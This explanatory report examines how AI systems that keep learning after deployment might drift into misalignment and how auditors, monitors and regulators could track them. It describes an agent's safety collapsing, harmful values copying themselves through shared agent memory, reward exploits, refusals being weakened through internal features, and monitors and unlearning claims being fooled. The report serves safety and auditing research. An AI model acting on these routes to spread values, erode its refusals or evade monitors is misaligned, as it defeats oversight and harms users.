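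Timing matters because a model without memory loses its conclusions when the session ends, while an agent that learns during use can save and build on them. But this route is almost entirely conjecture. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger systematisation. An agent could become very good at questioning its methods without ever questioning its instructions, and even if it did question them, good initial training might keep its values stable.

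**Values spread between copies.** Agents that work together may share a memory, as Claude Code agents already do when they use the same CLAUDE.md file, so one agent's conclusions can influence the others. Subramani and colleagues cite Alex Mallen's argument that values which favour long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because an agent with such values has a reason to pass them on.

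This could matter even if such values are rare. Suppose a shared memory contains 1,000 ordinary notes and one note that leads agents to write another copy of it in every round of work. If the ordinary notes stay as they are, the number of copies doubles each round and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds, slightly more than half of the memory. Removing duplicates would stop this simple version, but it might miss copies that are worded differently.

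Observers have already seen an indirect form of spread, in which people pass on the text. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that encourage users to post prompts that others can use to recreate the same persona. The spread of harmful values through a shared memory is a prediction, and Subramani and colleagues don't report a case of it.

They suggest that the routes could build on each other. An agent might acquire a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general goal through reflection and then pass that goal to other agents. The evidence is much better for the first step than for the other two, so the whole chain is worth testing for, but there isn't yet enough evidence to predict that it will happen.

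Developers currently finish with safety training and then freeze the model, which Subramani and colleagues call the last-mover advantage. Developers lose this advantage if an agent keeps learning during use, because safety training no longer comes last. The agent could also learn material that its developer had filtered out of the pretraining data. A malicious user could supply this material one piece at a time, which would be harder for a filter to detect than a complete dataset uploaded for fine-tuning.

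### Testing how a system changes over time

If nobody can test every version, evaluators might instead study how a system changes over time. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this trajectory-centred evaluation. They describe a system by its behavioural profile, which covers what it can do and tends to do, and treat learning as movement from one profile to another. Evaluators would try to find out which profiles the system can reach and forecast which one a particular copy will move to.

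To explore the possible paths, evaluators would build test environments that simulate long histories of use. The system would work through many sessions with scripted inputs, simulated users who react to its answers, or tasks it chooses itself. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning, run ordinary capability and safety tests, and then switch learning back on. Many parallel runs would show how often normal use leads to a dangerous profile and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

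The same runs would supply training data for a monitor. Each record would contain the system's state at one point, the experiences that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. A monitor trained on these records could watch a deployed copy and estimate, for example, the chance that its refusal rate will fall below 90% within the next 20 sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want monitors to report the uncertainty of their estimates and flag cases that are becoming hard to predict.

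Realistic histories may be hard to simulate. Subramani and colleagues point out that an agent's memory could hold months of connected events, in which one decision led to the next. Evaluators can generate a memory of the same size, but reproducing those chains of cause and effect is much harder.

A narrower version is more practical. *ContinualDrive* (2026) evaluates a series of weight updates to a driving planner, the software that decides where a car should go. It compares the planner after each update with the version originally deployed, counts the cases that got worse, reports the worst stage, and repeats the training with another random seed. However, a general-purpose assistant has far more kinds of behaviour to track than a planner, which has a single job.

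### Why the forecasts might fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, both of which are familiar from the study of physical systems.

A system may be so sensitive that tiny differences grow until forecasts become useless, as happens with the weather. Suppose a monitor measures a copy's refusal rate with an error of 0.01 percentage points, and learning doubles any such difference in each session. After n sessions, the error is:

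0.01 × 2ⁿ

The error is 0.32 points after five sessions and 10.24 after ten. A monitor that is 100 times as precise delays the same error by only about seven sessions, because the error doubles each session and 2⁷ is 128.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Suppose an assistant decides whether to refuse a certain kind of harmful request by looking up three random past cases in its memory and doing what it did in most of them. Its new decisions then replace the old cases. If p is the share of past cases in which it refused, the share in the next round will be about:

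3p² − 2p³

The first few rounds look like this for two starting points:

| Round | Starting at 60% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The assistant ends up refusing almost every request if it starts above 50%, and complying with almost every one if it starts below. Evaluators who ran a thousand histories that all started above 60% would see the assistant become safer every time. They could easily miss that a deployed copy might end up almost always complying if a run of persuasive users pushed it below 50%.

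Real memories may reinforce themselves in a similar way. *MemEvoBench* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which agents followed their past experience, so errors in memory produced more errors. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, an agent's safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. Monitoring only its safety scores would have given little warning.

Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of diverging histories shows sensitivity, and one bad history shows another end state, but no number of good histories proves that neither exists. If 1,000 simulated histories all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures among a million users. This limit holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and an attacker would deliberately behave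 differently.

Pacchiardi and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question whether today's systems have these properties to a dangerous degree, and they recommend starting with the memory features already in use.

### Limiting and reversing what a system learns

The argument about timing is strongest for a system that can change without limit and in a form nobody can read. Subramani and colleagues say all the risks they discuss are much more severe in such a system, and they hope companies won't release one to the public. Developers can avoid building such a system in several ways.

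Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it moves too far. Choosing the distance is difficult. A limit on changes to the weights could miss a small adapter that causes broad misalignment, and a limit on average behaviour could miss the loss of a refusal that is rarely needed. A useful bound therefore needs separate limits for the behaviours that matter most.

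Developers can also store what the system learns as readable text. A person or another model can then inspect, correct or delete each entry, and a filter can check what the agent decided to keep. But the text can be hard to judge. The strategies that weakened refusals in *Your Agent May Misevolve* came from the agent's own coding work, so an inspector looking for openly harmful instructions might have found nothing wrong. Text files are also easy to copy, so a harmful persona could spread more easily as text than in weights.

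AI systems that keep everything they learn as text in their input may not be able to do the hardest work. Subramani and colleagues think this approach might be enough to automate most white-collar jobs, but they quote Steven Byrnes's argument that no such system could invent whole new fields of knowledge. If systems that change their weights turn out to be much more capable, competition could push developers towards them. Subramani and colleagues suggest that companies might then use these systems internally and release frozen snapshots to the public.

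Developers can also test each update before deploying it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, recommends collecting experience during use but updating the model offline, then deploying the updated model only if it passes tests on old tasks, new tasks and safety constraints. This gives the developer largely the same control as before release, but it slows learning. Cursor's cycle shows that such testing can be done several times a day, although tests that fit into a few hours can't be as thorough as a full safety evaluation.

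Pacchiardi and colleagues propose gates based on how far ahead a monitor can predict. In the doubling example, a developer who can tolerate an error of about 10 points would stop the system from accumulating experience after ten sessions until someone retested it. The developer could also look for an update rule that shrinks the differences between copies. If every session halved them, two copies that started 10 points apart would be about 0.01 points apart after ten sessions, and forecasts would become easier over time.

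If a gate or monitor fails, the developer can roll the system back to a saved version. The method of updating determines how much storage the saved versions need. For a model the size of GPT-3, saving one version for each of a million users would take about 35 terabytes with the small adapters that Hu and colleagues used, but 350,000 terabytes with full sets of weights. A rollback discards anything useful the system has learned since that version was saved, and it can't undo what the system has already done.

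Some checks don't depend on the version. Chan mentions classifiers that examine a system's inputs, outputs or internal activations while it runs. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

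### The case for learning in use

Learning in use can also make a system safer, because the developer can correct it sooner. In simulated training, a model that exploits a flaw in the reward gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. Their two examples support this, since the company found and fixed both problems. But this only works if somebody notices the problem, and a user who asks for something harmful and gets it has no reason to complain. User feedback is therefore a poor way to detect weakened refusals.

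Subramani and colleagues list quicker correction among the benefits of continual learning. If an agent behaves badly in a new situation, the developer could retrain it promptly, which might work better than the usual fix of adding an instruction to its prompt. They caution that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good values equally well.

The post describes two other benefits. If an agent's memory were written in ordinary language, monitors could see what the agent knows as well as what it is doing. An agent that remembers its past actions could give a fuller account of them, provided it is honest. The post names the automation of AI safety research as a fourth benefit but doesn't elaborate.

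A frozen model has risks too, because the world changes and the model then meets situations that nobody tested. If CodeBot's training ends in January, its training data won't cover a library released in March, and it may keep recommending code in which researchers have since found a security flaw. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that deployed systems are often no better on day 500 than on day one and keep making the same kinds of mistake.

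*Position* concludes that developers who receive continuous feedback on a system's performance may be losing performance by freezing its behaviour after training. It accepts that a system that keeps changing would need continual evaluation. It also recommends treating checkpoints as evolving rather than as separate versions. This would make evaluation harder, because a tester needs to know which system a result describes.

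A frozen model has the same faults for every user, so when one user finds a fault, the developer can reproduce it and fix it for everyone. If each copy learns separately, a fault in one copy may not exist in the others, and fixing it may leave different faults in other copies. A system that learns centrally and sends every user the same tested update avoids this problem, but any mistake the tests miss reaches all users at once.

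## Auditability: what can be inspected, and how long a finding stays valid

Whether all users share one version of a system or each has a different one, somebody has to check it. An auditor may want to know three things:

- How a version behaves. The auditor can test this directly, provided the version tested is the one people use.
- What caused a particular behaviour. This usually requires access to the system's parts, or to an earlier version for comparison.
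- What the developer did in training. If a developer claims to have left a person's medical records out of the data, tests of the finished model can't settle it, so the auditor needs records.

### How far a test result carries over

Suppose an auditor tests a model and the developer then updates it. On any prompt, the new version can fail only if the old version also failed or the two versions handled the prompt differently. Therefore:

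new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of prompts handled differently

Suppose the auditor tested the old version on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and saw no failures. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the update changed how the model handles at most 2% of such prompts, the new version fails on at most about 2.1%.

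Two versions rarely give identical responses, so the auditor has to decide which responses count as the same. The bound holds only if responses that count as the same either both pass or both fail. A comparison that records only whether the model refused would not detect that a new version gives the wrong dose of a drug. The auditor also has to estimate the 2% from a sample. If 60 responses out of 3,000 changed, the true share could be as high as about 2.5%, and combining two estimates that each have 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

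The new limit is about 20 times as high as the old one, but the auditor can lower it by judging only the 60 responses that changed. If none of them is a failure, the new version has also passed all 3,000 prompts, and the limit returns to 0.1%. If an expert needs ten minutes per response, this takes 10 hours instead of the 500 needed to judge all 3,000. After a full retraining that changed a third of the responses, it would take about 167 hours. The time saved depends on how many responses changed, so a large in-place update could also save little. The method also requires that the developer didn't train on the test prompts.

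The limits add up over successive updates. After ten updates that each change 2%, the bound is 20.1%, unless the auditor compares the latest version directly with the one originally tested.

The bound gives little assurance about rare requests. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a particular weapon, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none. An update could then reverse every refusal of that request without changing any response in the sample. To address this, the auditor can test a separate set of dangerous requests and apply the bound within that set.

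Attackers are harder to allow for, because they choose their prompts. With a failure rate of 0.1%, even an attacker who picked prompts of the tested kind at random would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. Real attackers look for weak points, so they should need fewer attempts. A small change in average behaviour is no evidence that an update is free of new weak points.

### Whether people use the version that was tested

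An outside auditor often can't tell which version of a model is answering. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes to those models. All nine label their versions, and seven publish safety figures, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main", the name of a product line. Customers can request dated versions, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the report which of these it tested.

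A label can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Companies can change a system's instructions, its safety filters, or which model handles each request without changing any weights. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that affects users without proper public notice.

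Either method allows unannounced updates, but small ones are probably easier to miss. Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, which cover launches much better than changes to existing models. Only two companies flag changes that matter for safety. A fully retrained model is more likely to be launched with a new name and a new safety report.

Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already offers a partial remedy by labeling each version with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. Changing any part of the files changes the hash, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later. Someone who can't see the files still has to trust that the host is running the files that match the hash.

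Six of the nine companies also hinder independent testing through terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that ban competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. One person did the scoring in *Silent Updates*, although a co-author checked the evidence. The scores cover only public information, and some companies may keep much better records internally.

### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

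A text memory is the easiest place to look for the cause of a fault. Suppose an assistant with 200 saved notes starts recommending a discontinued drug. An auditor can read the notes and, if none looks suspicious, remove half of them and repeat the request to see whether the fault remains. Halving the candidates each time isolates a single responsible note in at most eight tests. The search is harder if two notes cause the fault together, or if the model's answers vary so much that each test needs repeating.

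When an update is stored as an adapter, an auditor can compare the system's behaviour with the adapter on and off. If a fault appears only when it is on, the adapter contributed to it. This test can trace a fault to the update, but not to specific training examples. If the developer merges the adapter into the model and discards the separate copy, the auditor can no longer run the test.

In-place updates cannot be switched off, but developers can search saved checkpoints for the update that introduced a fault. If the fault appeared somewhere in a series of 40 updates and then persisted, a binary search finds that update in at most six tests. A full retraining run also has checkpoints, but most are incomplete models without safety training, so the point at which a fault first appears is harder to interpret.

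### Comparing the internals of two versions

Auditors can also look for changes they didn't think to test for. Model diffing compares two models' activations or outputs to find how they differ. It works best when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because their activations then mostly keep the same meaning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its original on the opening of 10,000 random web texts, recorded the activations in the middle layer, and calculated:

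δ = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original)

They translated δ into the words it most resembled. They also added multiples of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerated what the training had changed. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

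The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. With five chances to question the two models in each case, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models tested. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. The detailed content was harder to recover. The agent with the results received one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

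These were unusually easy cases. The traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, and even one ordinary document for every ten specialized ones clearly weakened them. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left few or no detectable traces. The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model becomes biased toward the training subject in all contexts because every example shares it.

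Replay mixes in old data to protect earlier knowledge, but that data may make an update harder to interpret.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data by comparing outputs instead of activations. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. For each token v after a text x, they calculated:

Δ(v, x) = v's logit in the fine-tuned model − v's logit in the original

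They suggest using about 1,000 ordinary texts and 30 positions in each, which gives 30,000 comparisons. The method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. It found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with two parts ordinary to one part special text.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward systems prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. Words connected to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", appeared near the top of the list. Some matches, such as "math", were much vaguer and would mean little to an auditor who didn't already know the beliefs. A belief about colour words in Spanish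 answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

### Comparing a model with its retrained replacement

Subtracting activations doesn't work for two models trained from different random weights, because the 500th activation in the middle layer may respond to cooking in one model and to dates in the other. Comparing logits avoids this problem if both models divide text into the same tokens, but Kocher and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. Many logits would probably differ between separately trained models for reasons unrelated to the change an auditor is looking for.

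Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, developed a method for comparing separately trained models. A crosscoder is a network that learns to describe two models' activations using one list of features, each ideally standing for a recognisable idea. Their version reserves some features for one model, some for the other and the rest for both. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations, then tested promising features by strengthening or weakening them and watching how the model's answers changed.

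Researchers who compared a Llama model with a Qwen model found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they weakened it, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. They also found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known about that behaviour in advance, so comparing models this way can reveal differences nobody was looking for.

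Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so an auditor would have many false leads to check. Across five runs with different settings or random seeds, the broad feature for party positions appeared every time, but some narrower ones appeared in only two or three. An auditor therefore learns little from a single run that finds no dangerous feature. A retrained successor built on mostly the same data may be easier to match with its predecessor than the models Jiralerspong and Bricken compared, which came from different companies.

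Auditors can sometimes compare two models, which is called model diffing, without access to their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe the differences between two models in plain words. An improved version of this approach did about as well as one that looked for internal features, and it usually found more general differences. It should work equally well for updated and retrained models. Auditors therefore have some extra tools when a new model shares weights with the old version, but they can still compare models that don't.

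### Monitoring safety mechanisms directly

If researchers knew which internal mechanisms produce refusals, they could check after every batch of updates whether those mechanisms were still there. Fazl Barez proposes this in his account for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, arguing that checking 50 known features would be far quicker than testing a wide range of prompts. The check might also give an early warning, because a mechanism could weaken before the model's answers change. Barez acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet, since current methods describe a model that doesn't change.

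The refusal-direction results show how such a check could mislead, since a model can keep its original direction and stay unsafe, or keep refusing while making little use of that direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also cite work that found several separate refusal directions, or a mechanism spread more widely than any single direction. A fixed list of 50 features could miss a new mechanism that replaced an old one. For now, a change in a known mechanism is a good reason to run more behavioural tests, but the lack of a change doesn't justify skipping them.

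### Why finished weights can't prove what was in the data

A developer who receives a deletion request may claim that the current model was never trained on the person's record. The weights can't prove this, because different data can produce exactly the same weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, which estimates a typical value, and its loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². The gradient is then w − x. Training averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, so a batch containing 2 and 4 gives w − 3, as does a batch containing 1 and 5. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, either batch moves it to 0.3. Someone who sees only this change can't tell whether the model trained on the 2.

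Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, and report that it works on standard neural networks and datasets. A dishonest developer can search for substitute batches that produce nearly the same training step, and could then claim to have removed a record even though the model has not changed.

This undermines a common test for methods that edit an existing model to remove data. Researchers had counted a method as successful if the edited weights were close to those of a model retrained without the data. But training without the data might also have produced the original weights, so the same model would count as both containing the data and having had it removed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can offer evidence only about the procedure it followed.

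The argument applies to full retraining as well. Retraining without a record removes that record's direct influence, but an outsider can't confirm from the new weights that the developer left it out. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work showing that membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular record, can't reliably confirm this or rule it out.

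### Records of training

A training log can provide evidence of how a model was trained. Thudi and colleagues describe a scheme called proof of learning, in which the developer saves checkpoints along with the data batches and settings used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that the results are close to the saved checkpoints. The verifier has to accept small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and this tolerance makes forgery easier.

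A developer can make a log harder to alter by chaining its entries together. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) starts with fingerprints of the dataset and the initial weights. After each step or checkpoint, it records the documents used, the test results and a fingerprint of the new weights, then calculates:

hₜ = hash(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Changing entry 10 changes h₁₀ and every value after it. If the developer gave an auditor the final value before a deletion request arrived, the developer couldn't later swap in a forged batch undetected. The chain doesn't prevent the developer from recording false entries during training, so an auditor still needs to repeat some steps.

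The records an auditor needs depend on the kind of update:

| Update | Records needed | What they still leave open |
|---|---|---|
| In-place | The starting checkpoint, and the data, order and settings for every later round | What went into the starting model, if another company trained it |
| Adapter | A fingerprint of the frozen model, the adapter's data and settings, and the times when it was on | What went into the frozen model |
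| Text memory | A dated history of entries added, changed and deleted, with their sources | Why the model followed one entry and ignored another |
| Full retraining | The complete data, starting weights, code and settings for the whole run | Whether an older model wrote some of the data, unless somebody recorded its origin |

Full retraining needs the most records, but one developer can hold them all. An incremental update adds fewer, but an auditor who wants the model's full history also needs the records of every earlier training stage, back to the random initial weights. For instance, Cursor can document the training it added to Kimi K2.5, but only Moonshot can document how it trained Kimi K2.5 itself.

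Cryptography might let developers prove such claims without publishing their data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the committed data, which could include whether it contains a certain record.

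The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving a full training run as computationally prohibitive for models like those behind today's chatbots. Proving a short update should take less computation because the update has fewer steps, but the proof would cover only that update.

Liang and colleagues instead prove how a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For the operations Liang and colleagues tested, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof could tie a test result to a particular set of weights, which is part of what Abraham and Bucknall found missing, but it does not show which data the developer used.

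### Drift limits, update logs and separate parts

The carry-over bound gives one way to set the drift limit that Barez suggests for systems that keep changing. Suppose a regulator tolerates a failure rate of 0.5%, and tests have shown that the original version's rate is below 0.1%. The system may then respond differently to at most 0.4% of prompts before somebody has to judge its new responses. An evaluator who repeats 3,000 prompts can find at most six changed responses and still conclude with 95% confidence that the system is within that limit. A useful update would often exceed the 0.4% limit, so a strict limit would mostly serve to trigger further checks.

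Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a smaller measured drift would require updated documentation, and any change to parts such as filters or system instructions would require a log entry. This covers changes that a limit on weights would miss. But they warn that companies might keep behaviour steady on the reference prompts while it drifts elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting trusted outsiders keep some secret, would make this harder.

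Barez's second proposal is to require detailed logs of what a system learned after release. Developers can easily log the data a model trained on, but not what it learned from them. In CodeBot's case, each conversation would look harmless on its own, and only thousands of them together would cause the problem. A log would still help an investigator find when behaviour changed and which data arrived just before.

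Logs of user conversations also create a privacy problem. If a user asks a company to delete a conversation, the company can't honor the request and also keep a copy to prove what happened in training. It could keep only a fingerprint of the conversation, but then an auditor couldn't repeat the training step that used the conversation.

A third proposal is to separate the parts of a system that learn from stable parts that would produce its safety behaviour. Additive updating partly does this already, and an auditor can use a hash to confirm that the frozen weights haven't changed. The system may still behave differently, since even a very small adapter can cause broad misalignment. A separate frozen filter that checks the system's answers would be better protected, because updates to the learning part can't change it. But the system could still learn to produce harmful answers that the filter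 doesn't detect, so the auditor would have to test the two together.

### When the law requires a new assessment

Regulators have to decide which updates need a new assessment. Under existing rules, that decision depends more on whether the developer planned the change than on how the developer trained the model.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A system that is substantially modified will need a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the technical documentation.

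The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

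Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras, as long as each new version still detects at least 90% of cases on a fixed test set. This works because the task is narrow and the company can measure success. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to list in advance everything the assistant might learn, or to choose tests that cover it all.

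For general-purpose models, the method of training matters in European law. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model. An incremental update therefore normally continues an existing model, whose documentation the provider must keep up to date. Full retraining with a new large run creates a new model.

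Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Under the guidelines, it generally takes on a provider's duties for its modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. Computing power is a poor guide to how much an update changes behaviour, since the experiments on emergent misalignment changed it with only a few thousand examples. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many other changes to a deployed system.

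Learning during use makes such thresholds even less reliable. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A model could gain dangerous abilities from its users after its training compute has been calculated. He expects pressure for continuous monitoring, or for rules on how developers allow their models to change, and warns that monitoring each user's copy could invade privacy.

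He also asks who should be liable when several parties have shaped a model. In his example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may not have been able to detect it, and the developer, who had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. Saved versions from each stage would help a court establish when the discrimination began, but not which of the three should have prevented it.
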